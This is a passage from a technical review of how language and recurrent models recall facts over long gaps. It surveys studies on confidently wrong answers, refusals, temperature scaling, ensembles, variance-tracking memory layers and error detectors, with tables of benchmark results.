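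The account also predicts poorly which wrong code a model will give. Invented codes matched a learned one 17 to 21 times as often as expected by chance, but only about 16% of those matches belonged to the entity with the nearest centre. Liang and colleagues attribute most of the rest to a general bias of the output layer towards codes from training. The evidence that a hidden state can carry a warning absent from the output is stronger than the evidence for basins. No one has tested whether a recurrent model's hidden states carry a similar warning when the gap is longer than in training.

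### Why larger models make more of their errors confidently

Liang and colleagues also examined twelve ordinary language models on general-knowledge questions. Larger models were wrong less often, but more of their errors had an entropy below 0.1. The researchers explain this by the difference Δ between the two highest scores. Entropy falls below 0.1 once Δ exceeds a threshold Δ*, which is about 5. If Δ on wrong answers follows an exponential distribution with mean Δ̄, the share of wrong answers that are confident is

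C = P(Δ > Δ*) = exp(−Δ*/Δ̄)

For Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Δ̄ was 0.86 and Δ* was 5.50, so the formula gives 0.2% as the share of wrong answers that are confident. For the version with 14 billion, Δ̄ was 3.01 and Δ* was 4.75, which gives 21%. The measured shares on one set of questions were 0.3% and about 20%. The larger model was wrong on 32% of these questions, compared with 82% for the smaller one, but it was confidently wrong on 7% of all questions, compared with about 0.2% for the smaller one.

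This does not prove that the larger model is worse calibrated, because it may also give many more correct answers with low entropy. But training that widens the difference between the top two scores can also widen it on questions the model gets wrong, which matters for recall over long gaps.

### A note that keeps only the wrong total

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) studied what models do with a damaged written memory. In one problem, 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each cost $46, but a false hint that the pens together cost $27 leads the model to a total of $55. A new session then receives only a short note about the first session, and the user says the pens subtotal is wrong. The note contains either the list of items, the wrong total, or nothing.

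With the list of items, the two models in the main experiment recovered the correct total in 99% to 100% of cases. With only the wrong total, no model could have calculated the right one, so the correct response was to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 always refused when given an empty note. When given the wrong total, Llama answered wrongly in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. All of Grok's wrong answers repeated the old total, as did more than half of Llama's.

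Two other models also did worse with the wrong total than with an empty note, DeepSeek by 83 percentage points and Qwen 2.5 7B by 39. The four models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused in both cases. However, GPT-4o mini always refused when it chose the most likely token at each step but answered wrongly in 29% of cases when it sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

Kwon then changed the answer format. One version let the model write "insufficient" in the answer field, and another required a number. The table shows percentages for the note with the wrong total.

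| Model | Wrong answer, free text | Wrong answer, "insufficient" allowed | Old total repeated, number required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 48 | 49 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus | 0 | 0 | 85 |

Giving the models an explicit way to decline stopped Grok's errors but increased Llama's. When Kwon required a number, every model often repeated the old total. When the note was empty and a number was still required, no model gave that total, so it must have come from the note. Sonnet still declined in half of those cases, even though the format did not allow it.

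The results were similar for actions in a simulated shop, where a correct exchange depended on details that the note had lost. When GPT-5.4 could hand the case to a human, it always did. Without that option, it made a wrong exchange in 79% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 made one in 4% and refused in at least 75%. Llama 3.3 70B made a wrong exchange in 96% of cases even though it could have handed the case over. Large models therefore do not always decline.

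Kwon calls these wrong answers confident, but he measured what the models wrote in the answer field, not the probabilities. In a further test on booking dialogues, Opus gave a wrong time in 49% of cases when the note contained a wrong time, and in 0% when the note was empty. Each time it gave a wrong time, it added that the time was unverified, but a program that reads only the answer field would miss this warning.

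The experiment also differs from confident wrong recall as defined here, because the model correctly read a note that did not contain the right answer. The closest parallel is a transformer that attends to an outdated write, where the wrong value also looks just like a right one.

A partly preserved memory can be just as misleading. When the note had room for only some of the items, Opus gave the sum of those items as the total in all 96 trials, without warning. After Kwon added a line stating how many of the original items the note still contained, Opus pointed out the gap or refused in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama did so in only 6.

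In one small test on Llama, Kwon varied the amount of unrelated filler between the model's error and the user's correction, keeping the whole conversation in the prompt. With the most filler, a vague correction led to the right answer in 50% of trials, up from 17% with no filler. A correction that named the error succeeded in 79%, up from 62%. Kwon suggests that the filler weakened the influence of the earlier mistake. If so, a longer gap can improve accuracy when the earlier value is wrong.

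### Facts at a distance in long texts

Developers of commercial language models, and of many open ones, usually do not publish the gaps that occurred in training, so a fact 100,000 tokens before the question may or may not be outside the training range. Researchers can vary the gap when testing these models, but they can only presume that it is longer than in training.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* comes closest to varying only the gap. Its main experiments insert filler between a problem and the question about it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the relevant text word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than without filler. Accuracy also fell when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the problem and the question, which left the distance between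 them as the only difference from the short version.

The researchers tested recitation separately from problem solving, so a successful recitation does not prove that the model used the text when it answered. They measured accuracy, not confidence. In one example, a model mistakenly refused to answer. After 25,000 spaces, it correctly restated that x1 is 100 and that x2 equals x1, then wrote that it could not determine x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

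Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested how an instruction not to invent affects recall in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted made-up facts at various positions in novels by Balzac, which they shortened to between 10% and 100% of each model's maximum input length. The ordinary prompt asked for the most logical answer. The strict prompt told the model to write "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the fact was absent, and "Don't make it up." The table shows percentages at each model's maximum input length, averaged over positions.

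| Model | Maximum length (tokens) | Stated facts found, ordinary | Stated facts found, strict | Absent facts invented, ordinary | Absent facts invented, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99 | 97 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89 | 72 | 27 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68 | 67 | 22 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99 | 97 | 16 | 13 |

For GPT-5 mini, the strict prompt reduced both invented answers and the share of facts found by 17 percentage points. The additional misses are probably refusals, because the strict prompt differed from the ordinary one mainly in giving the model the option to refuse. But refusals and wrong answers both scored zero, so the 11% of facts that GPT-5 mini missed under the ordinary prompt could be either.

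Under the strict prompt, GPT-5 mini failed mostly on facts in the middle or later parts of texts longer than 60% of its limit. On questions that required an inference, its accuracy fell to near zero for facts in the last quarter of the longest texts. The questions came after the text, so these worst failures occurred at some of the shortest gaps. The total length of the text therefore mattered more than the gap, as it did for the Mamba-2 models that missed passkeys near the end of very long texts.

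A model can also look careful just because it refuses too often. In another test at the maximum length, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts around the middle of the text. GPT-5 mini found six of them with the ordinary prompt. With the strict prompt, it never invented an absent fact but found none of the ten, the same scores a model would get by refusing every question.

### When long texts lead to refusals and when to invention

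Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models about a fictional world with 8,780 named entities, in texts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall was nearly perfect up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. Near each model's length limit, refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. The models invented no answers to the 5,760 questions about absent facts. Loss of recall in a long text therefore need not lead to wrong answers. However, these figures do not show how confident the models were in the answers they did give.

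*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports the opposite for questions about entities that did not exist. Even at its best settings, every model tested at 200,000 tokens invented answers to more than 10% of these questions. At 32,000 tokens, 7 of 35 models stayed below 10%. Most models invented answers more often as the text grew, but three, including Llama 3.1 8B, did so less often at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so the contrast has no single clear cause.

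A model that recalls stored facts well may still answer questions about absent ones. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 88.3% of questions about single documents at 128,000 tokens but invented answers to 30.4% of questions about entities that did not exist. These inventions are not confident wrong recall, because no answer was stored.

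### Memory age in conversations

*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well memory systems for language-model agents keep facts about a user. It defines a fact's age as the number of conversation sessions since the fact first appeared. At eight points in a growing history, it tests whether systems can give a fact's current state, an earlier state or how the fact has changed. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for the first two points and the last two.

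| System | Current state, early → late | Earlier state, early → late | Change over time, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, reads the whole history | 68.8 → 32.7 | 66.2 → 44.2 | 49.0 → 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reads the whole history | 66.0 → 39.7 | 59.6 → 47.1 | 31.5 → 11.0 |
| HippoRAG-v2, searches the history | 69.7 → 45.4 | 67.6 → 50.9 | 33.0 → 13.4 |
| Mem0, keeps separate notes | 50.1 → 31.5 | 37.5 → 29.7 | 9.6 → 8.2 |

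The results show that recall gets worse as a conversation history grows, but not how much of the decline is due to the age of the facts. The history is longer at the late points, and a fact may have changed by then, so the model can confuse its old value with the new one. The late averages can also include facts that came up only recently.

The evidence was available for most of the questions answered incorrectly. In a sample of 300 questions, a simple search found the right session for 279, but the original system answered only 59 of the 300 correctly. When the researchers gave the relevant evidence directly to the answering model, it correctly answered between 80% and 84% of the questions that each system had missed despite a successful search. A system can therefore fail on a fact that is still in its records, much as some recurrent models failed to read pairs that a decoder could find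 in their state.

Long and colleagues separated refusals from wrong answers for two kinds of question. Mem0 refused 99.3% of questions about facts that the user had never mentioned. When a question contained a false statement about a known fact, Mem0 corrected the statement in only 14.6% of cases, mainly because it refused to answer in 82.5%. It made something up in 2.7%, compared with 18.1% for MIRIX, a system in which several agents manage the memory.

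They do not report the same split by age, so Qwen's accuracy could have fallen from 68.8% to 32.7% because of more refusals, more wrong answers or both. The researchers recorded a response type for every answer, so they could separate refusals from wrong answers at each age without running the systems again. Measuring confidence would also require the output probabilities.

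## Ways to make confidence fall when recall becomes unreliable

State passing and the distance curriculum help a model recall the right value over a long gap. The methods in this section leave many wrong answers uncorrected but are meant to lower the model's confidence in them, so that a user or a program can tell which answers to doubt. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and language models tested under other kinds of change between training and use, because hardly anyone has measured confidence in associative recall at gaps not seen in training.

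### One temperature for every question

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. Neither changes the order of the scores, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled questions held back from training. For a 110-layer image classifier with 100 categories, adjusting this single number reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

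In the earlier imaginary model with 64 values, accuracy at a gap of 1,536 was 25% and confidence was 0.95, so the top score was 7.09 above the others. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2.33 reduces that difference to 3.04 and the confidence to 0.25. This removes the 1.70 nats of loss that came from misplaced confidence, but three quarters of the answers are still wrong.

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-back questions come from the same distribution as the later ones. Longer gaps break this assumption. The table gives the temperature that would calibrate the imaginary model at each gap, and the confidence produced by the single temperature that works best for an equal mixture of the three gaps.

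| Gap | Accuracy | Confidence, unscaled | Calibrating temperature | Confidence at T = 1.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 768 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.68 | 0.61 |
| 1,536 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 2.33 | 0.53 |

A temperature fitted at a gap of 384 changes nothing at a gap of 1,536. One fitted at 1,536 cuts confidence at 384 to 0.40, although 99% of those answers are right, and raises their negative log-likelihood from 0.10 to 0.94 nats. A compromise between the two temperatures makes the model underconfident at short gaps and leaves it overconfident at long ones.

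A common correction for differences between training and test data is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the test cases. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this works only if the training data cover the test cases. Reweighting examples with gaps up to 384 cannot make up for the lack of examples with a gap of 1,536.

Temperature scaling can also help measure miscalibration. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) shows that a correction based only on a model's probabilities cannot reduce its NLL by more than its calibration error, measured in nats. A researcher could therefore fit a temperature on half of the questions at each gap and apply it to the other half. The reduction in NLL on the second half would estimate a lower bound on the calibration error at that gap, though a small reduction would not prove that the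 model is calibrated.

### A temperature that depends on the gap

One refinement is to use a separate temperature T(g) for each gap g, but this requires the gap to be available when the cue arrives. A researcher who generated the sequence knows the gap. A transformer keeps its past tokens, so it could search them for the earlier occurrence of the key. A fixed-state recurrent model has no record of when it stored a pair, and the number of tokens read so far gives only an upper limit on the gap. A separate list of keys and storage times would supply the gap, but it would grow with every pair, so total memory would no longer be fixed in size.

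A memory's reliability depends on what fills the gap as well as how long the gap is. Under the delta rule, varied filler interferes more than repeated filler, so a temperature fitted with one kind may not suit the other.

Each temperature must also be fitted to labelled questions from the conditions in which it will apply, though a small number may be enough. In *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, fitting temperatures and decision thresholds to 172 examples from a new source raised the F1 score on other examples from 0.603 to 0.699, while corrections fitted to the old data did badly. F1 measures classification, so this gain does not show that calibration improved.

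T(g) has to be extrapolated past the longest gap with labelled questions, and the curve may not be smooth. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) fitted temperatures to language models that apply the same layers repeatedly. The best temperature was about 1.00 at the full depth used in training, but jumped to between 1.38 and 1.63 at every shallower depth. Models trained at varying depths needed a temperature of about 1 at every depth. If gaps behave like depths, a curve fitted within the training range would miss the jump, and training on varied gaps would be the better remedy.

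Anyone with enough labelled questions at long gaps could also train the model on them, which might restore the right answers, so a gap-dependent temperature makes most sense when retraining is too expensive or has failed. Even then, the temperature hardly changes how questions at the same gap rank by confidence. If a model is equally confident about the pairs it remembers and the pairs it has lost, it will remain so, although its average confidence will be closer to its accuracy.

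### How calibration changes as inputs drift from training

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several other methods on inputs that differed increasingly from the training data. They distorted images in 16 ways, at five strengths each. In a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, used to predict clicks, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones. They fitted the temperatures only on unaltered data. The altered inputs still had correct answers, as recall questions do when the gap is long.

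One method was an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities from ten copies of a network trained from different random starting weights. The table shows the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) over all the alterations to the inputs.

| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images), median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
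| ImageNet (images), median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Advertisements, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Accuracy and calibration worsened with every method as the alterations grew stronger. Temperature scaling helped on images, but less than the ensemble, and on advertisements it was worse than no correction. The ensemble had no advantage in ECE on advertisements, but its median NLL was lower, at 0.55 nats compared with 0.79. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help on strongly distorted images, so the ensemble's benefit did not come from size alone.

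They also trained LSTMs to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and tested them on posts from ten others. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the unfamiliar posts. None of the topics the LSTMs could choose was correct for these posts, so the test resembles asking about a key that was never stored.

How much an ensemble helps with recall depends on how its members fail. Take ten copies of the imaginary model, each with 25% accuracy and 0.95 confidence. If all ten lose the same pairs and return the same wrong values, averaging changes nothing. If they lose the same pairs but return ten different wrong values, the confidence of the wrong answers falls to about 0.10, which is a clear warning, but the mean NLL stays at 5.37 nats because the correct value gets no more probability than before. If the copies fail independently, at least one of them returns the correct value in 94%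 of questions, and the NLL falls to 1.8 nats. The ensemble then also corrects many answers, so a study should report its accuracy as well as its confidence.

Copies of a recurrent model can differ greatly beyond the training range, as Goo and colleagues' runs did, so disagreement among copies could be used to lower confidence. But copies that all fall back on the same default value would agree on the wrong answer. An ensemble of ten also needs ten recurrent states and about ten times the computation of a single model.

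### What later studies confirmed

Later papers support the main finding about temperature scaling. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), corrections fitted after training improved the calibration of newer image classifiers under mild distortion. Under severe distortion, they helped much less and sometimes made calibration worse. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers on new subtypes of familiar categories. Temperature scaling lowered ECE by 18% to 57%, but ECE was still between 8% and 20% on the new subtypes, compared with about 2% or less on the familiar ones. A correction with more parameters transferred worse, probably because it overfitted the familiar subtypes.

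Whether temperature scaling appears to help can depend on the measure. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear images barely changed a geospatial model's ECE under cloud, at 0.403 compared with 0.400. Under the heaviest cloud, temperature scaling worsened the ECE but improved the NLL.

Results for sequence models are fewer and less uniform. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measured calibration throughout long answers by language models. The ECE of the uncorrected probabilities rose from about 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end. With corrections that sort confidence into bins, ECE started high, then fell and stayed much lower. This shows that corrected confidence need not become less calibrated as an answer gets longer, although position in an answer is not the same as the gap since a fact was stored.

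Confidence can also fall too far. Language models are known to tend to become less certain per token as they generate longer texts, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that this error built up at a similar rate in models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A correction that always lowers confidence with length would make the error worse.

Another approach is to train a model to state its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to do this both before and after reasoning. On two unfamiliar question sets, expected calibration error was lower than with the best method that states confidence only once, though calibration remained imperfect. Training a recall model this way would require examples of failed recall, which a model rarely produces if its recall is near-perfect at the gaps used in training.

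### Memories that track their own variance

Some recurrent models keep a running estimate of how uncertain their stored content is, instead of using a temperature that comes from outside the memory. They use the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements and updates both the estimate and its variance.

*Kalman Delta Networks*, from September 2026, treats each pair as a noisy measurement of the map from keys to values. Besides the memory matrix S, the model keeps a matrix P of variances. Before each write, it predicts how both have changed:

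Ŝₜ = Sₜ₋₁Dₜ

P̂ₜ = DₜPₜ₋₁Dₜ + Ωₜ

Here D contains the decay factors and Ω is the variance that each step adds. The model then computes the gain κ, which sets the strength and direction of the write, and updates both matrices:

κₜ = P̂ₜkₜ / (rₜ + kₜᵀP̂ₜkₜ)

Sₜ = Ŝₜ + (vₜ − Ŝₜkₜ)κₜᵀ

Pₜ = P̂ₜ − κₜkₜᵀP̂ₜ

The number r is the assumed noise in the new value. The update to S is the delta rule with κ in place of βk. The write is strong when the memory is uncertain and the new value is reliable, and weak when earlier evidence supports the stored value. Computing the full matrix P is too slow for large models, so Diagonal KDN keeps one variance for each entry of the key vector, and Isotropic KDN keeps one variance for each memory head.

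With a single stored number and a key of 1, the equations reduce to

p̂ = α²p + ω, κ = p̂/(p̂ + r), p = (1 − κ)p̂

Suppose the variance starts at 0.01, each step adds ω = 0.001, and nothing is written to this key. Without decay (α = 1), the variance is 0.11 after 100 steps and 1.01 after 1,000. The table compares this case with α = 0.99. The gain is the strength a new write would have at that step if r were 0.1.

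| Steps | Variance, α = 1 | Gain, α = 1 | Value left, α = 1 | Variance, α = 0.99 | Value left, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 100% | 0.010 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 100% | 0.045 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 100% | 0.050 | 0.004% |

The variance is a good measure of the gap's length when there is no decay. With decay, the variance levels off at about 0.05 while the stored value shrinks almost to zero, so the variance is nearly the same after 100 steps as after 1,000. A warning based on variance would have to compare it with the strength of the remaining stored value.

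Filler can also lower the variance. In Diagonal KDN, every write reduces the variance of each key entry it uses. An old pair whose key shares those entries could then look well supported, even though the new writes were for other keys and contained no information about it. This follows from the equations, but nobody has measured how often it happens in trained models.

### Whether the variance reaches the answer

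In Kalman Delta Networks, the read is o = Sq, which does not include the variance P. The variance sets only the strength of writes, so it affects the output probabilities only through the memory's contents. In the example without decay, the variance is about 100 times larger after 1,000 steps, but the read is unchanged. Confidence is therefore also unchanged if the later layers receive no other information about the gap.

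Better writes can still improve recall. The table shows the percentage of facts that models with 1.3 billion parameters found in single-needle tests, after training on texts of 4,000 tokens. KDA and GDN-2 are delta-rule models that do not track variance.

| Model | Repetitive filler, 4,000 | Repetitive filler, 8,000 | Essay text, 4,000 | Essay text, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 66.6 | 30.2 | 62.2 | 23.6 |
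| GDN-2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 67.4 | 28.0 |
| Isotropic KDN | 100.0 | 94.6 | 68.4 | 24.2 |
| Diagonal KDN | 99.8 | 99.8 | 74.6 | 25.8 |

Diagonal KDN was the best of the four in essay text at the trained length, but at twice that length it found only a quarter of the facts, slightly fewer than GDN-2. Yet its perplexity on ordinary text improved from 15.04 at 4,000 tokens to 14.67 at 32,000, a gain of 0.025 nats per word, so the failed recall again did not show up in perplexity. The study did not test calibration, so it is unknown whether the model was confident when it missed a fact.

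Dowling, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Memory by Design*, derive a similar layer with the full variance matrix. In their example, two keys have an overlap of 0.77, so under the delta rule a write to one changes the read for the other by 77% as much. Their layer reduces this to about 25% after repeated writes have made the other key's value more certain. They report better recall on sequences longer than those in training. Their equations also give the variance of the read, qᵀPq, which is the quantity needed to warn that recall is unreliable, but the layer passes on only the mean.

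One design, KLA+, lets the variance influence the answer. It is a variant of the model in *Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026), which normally uses only the mean. KLA+ averages its predictions over the range of memory contents that the variance allows. For example, if there are two possible values and the top one scores 5 more than the other, the confidence is 0.993. If that difference has a standard deviation of 10, averaging over it reduces the confidence to about 0.69. The effect is like a temperature that rises with the uncertainty of the memory, and the system doesn't have to know the gap between storing and asking.

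KLA+ was more accurate than the ordinary version on a compression task (88.9% against 85.0%) but less accurate on a fuzzy recall task (43.3% against 45.7%). Shaj and colleagues do not claim that the model's uncertainty is calibrated, and they leave the detection of hallucinations and unfamiliar inputs to future work. They also found that if no variance is added at each step, the filter keeps growing more certain as it receives evidence. The averaging lowers confidence at long gaps only if the model has learned a realistic variance for them, and training on short gaps may not teach it one. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) makes a related point about graph neural networks, that a variance estimate is informative but does not by itself determine the right temperature.

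### What an error detector has to achieve

A detector gives each answer a risk score, and the system refuses answers that score above a threshold. The system has to refuse nearly all the wrong answers but few of the correct ones. Using entropy as the risk score didn't achieve this on Liang and colleagues' invented codes, because refusing every wrong answer would have meant refusing almost all the correct ones too.

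Hidden states may contain signs of unreliable recall that the output scores lack, as the geometric margin suggested. In *UT-ACA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between its top two output scores, and the history of both. The language model wrote about fictional people while it had access to only part of the relevant text. The detector flagged 89.7% of the tokens that lacked support and correctly passed 81.3% of the others. With the score difference alone, the figures were 48.1% and 60.9%.

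Whether these rates are good enough depends on how often the model is wrong. The table applies them to 10,000 questions at two of the imaginary model's gaps.

| | Gap 384, 99% correct | Gap 1,536, 25% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 90 of 100 | 6,728 of 7,500 |
| Correct answers refused | 1,854 of 9,900 | 468 of 2,500 |
| Accuracy of the remaining answers | 99.9% | 72% |

At the short gap, the detector rejects about 20 correct answers for every error it catches. At the long gap, it removes most of the errors, but more than a quarter of the remaining answers are wrong.

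When the detector gives a warning, Zhou and colleagues give the model more of the text and have it generate the token again. A fixed-state recurrent model can do this only if the original text is still available. Zhou and colleagues also used the detector on three other benchmarks without retraining it, but there they measured answer quality, not how many errors the detector caught.

Pooling all gaps makes a detector look better than it is. With equal numbers of questions at the two gaps in the table, a detector that reports only the gap would have an AUROC of 0.89, because most of the wrong answers come from the long gap. Within either gap, its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. *TRACE* (2026) reports a similar check, in which a detector of language-model errors outperformed the alternatives within each group of short, medium and long answers. But that detector's probabilities became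 less accurate on tasks with a very different share of correct answers, and a longer gap also changes that share.

A convincing test would therefore fix the detector and its threshold using gaps of, say, up to 768, then apply both unchanged at 1,536. For each gap, it would report the share of wrong answers the detector missed and the share of correct answers it rejected. The test should include new kinds of filler and several training runs, because a detector could otherwise fit patterns specific to one sequence format or network. It should also include keys that were never stored and report those results separately, because detecting an absent key is a different task from detecting that a stored value has become unreliable.
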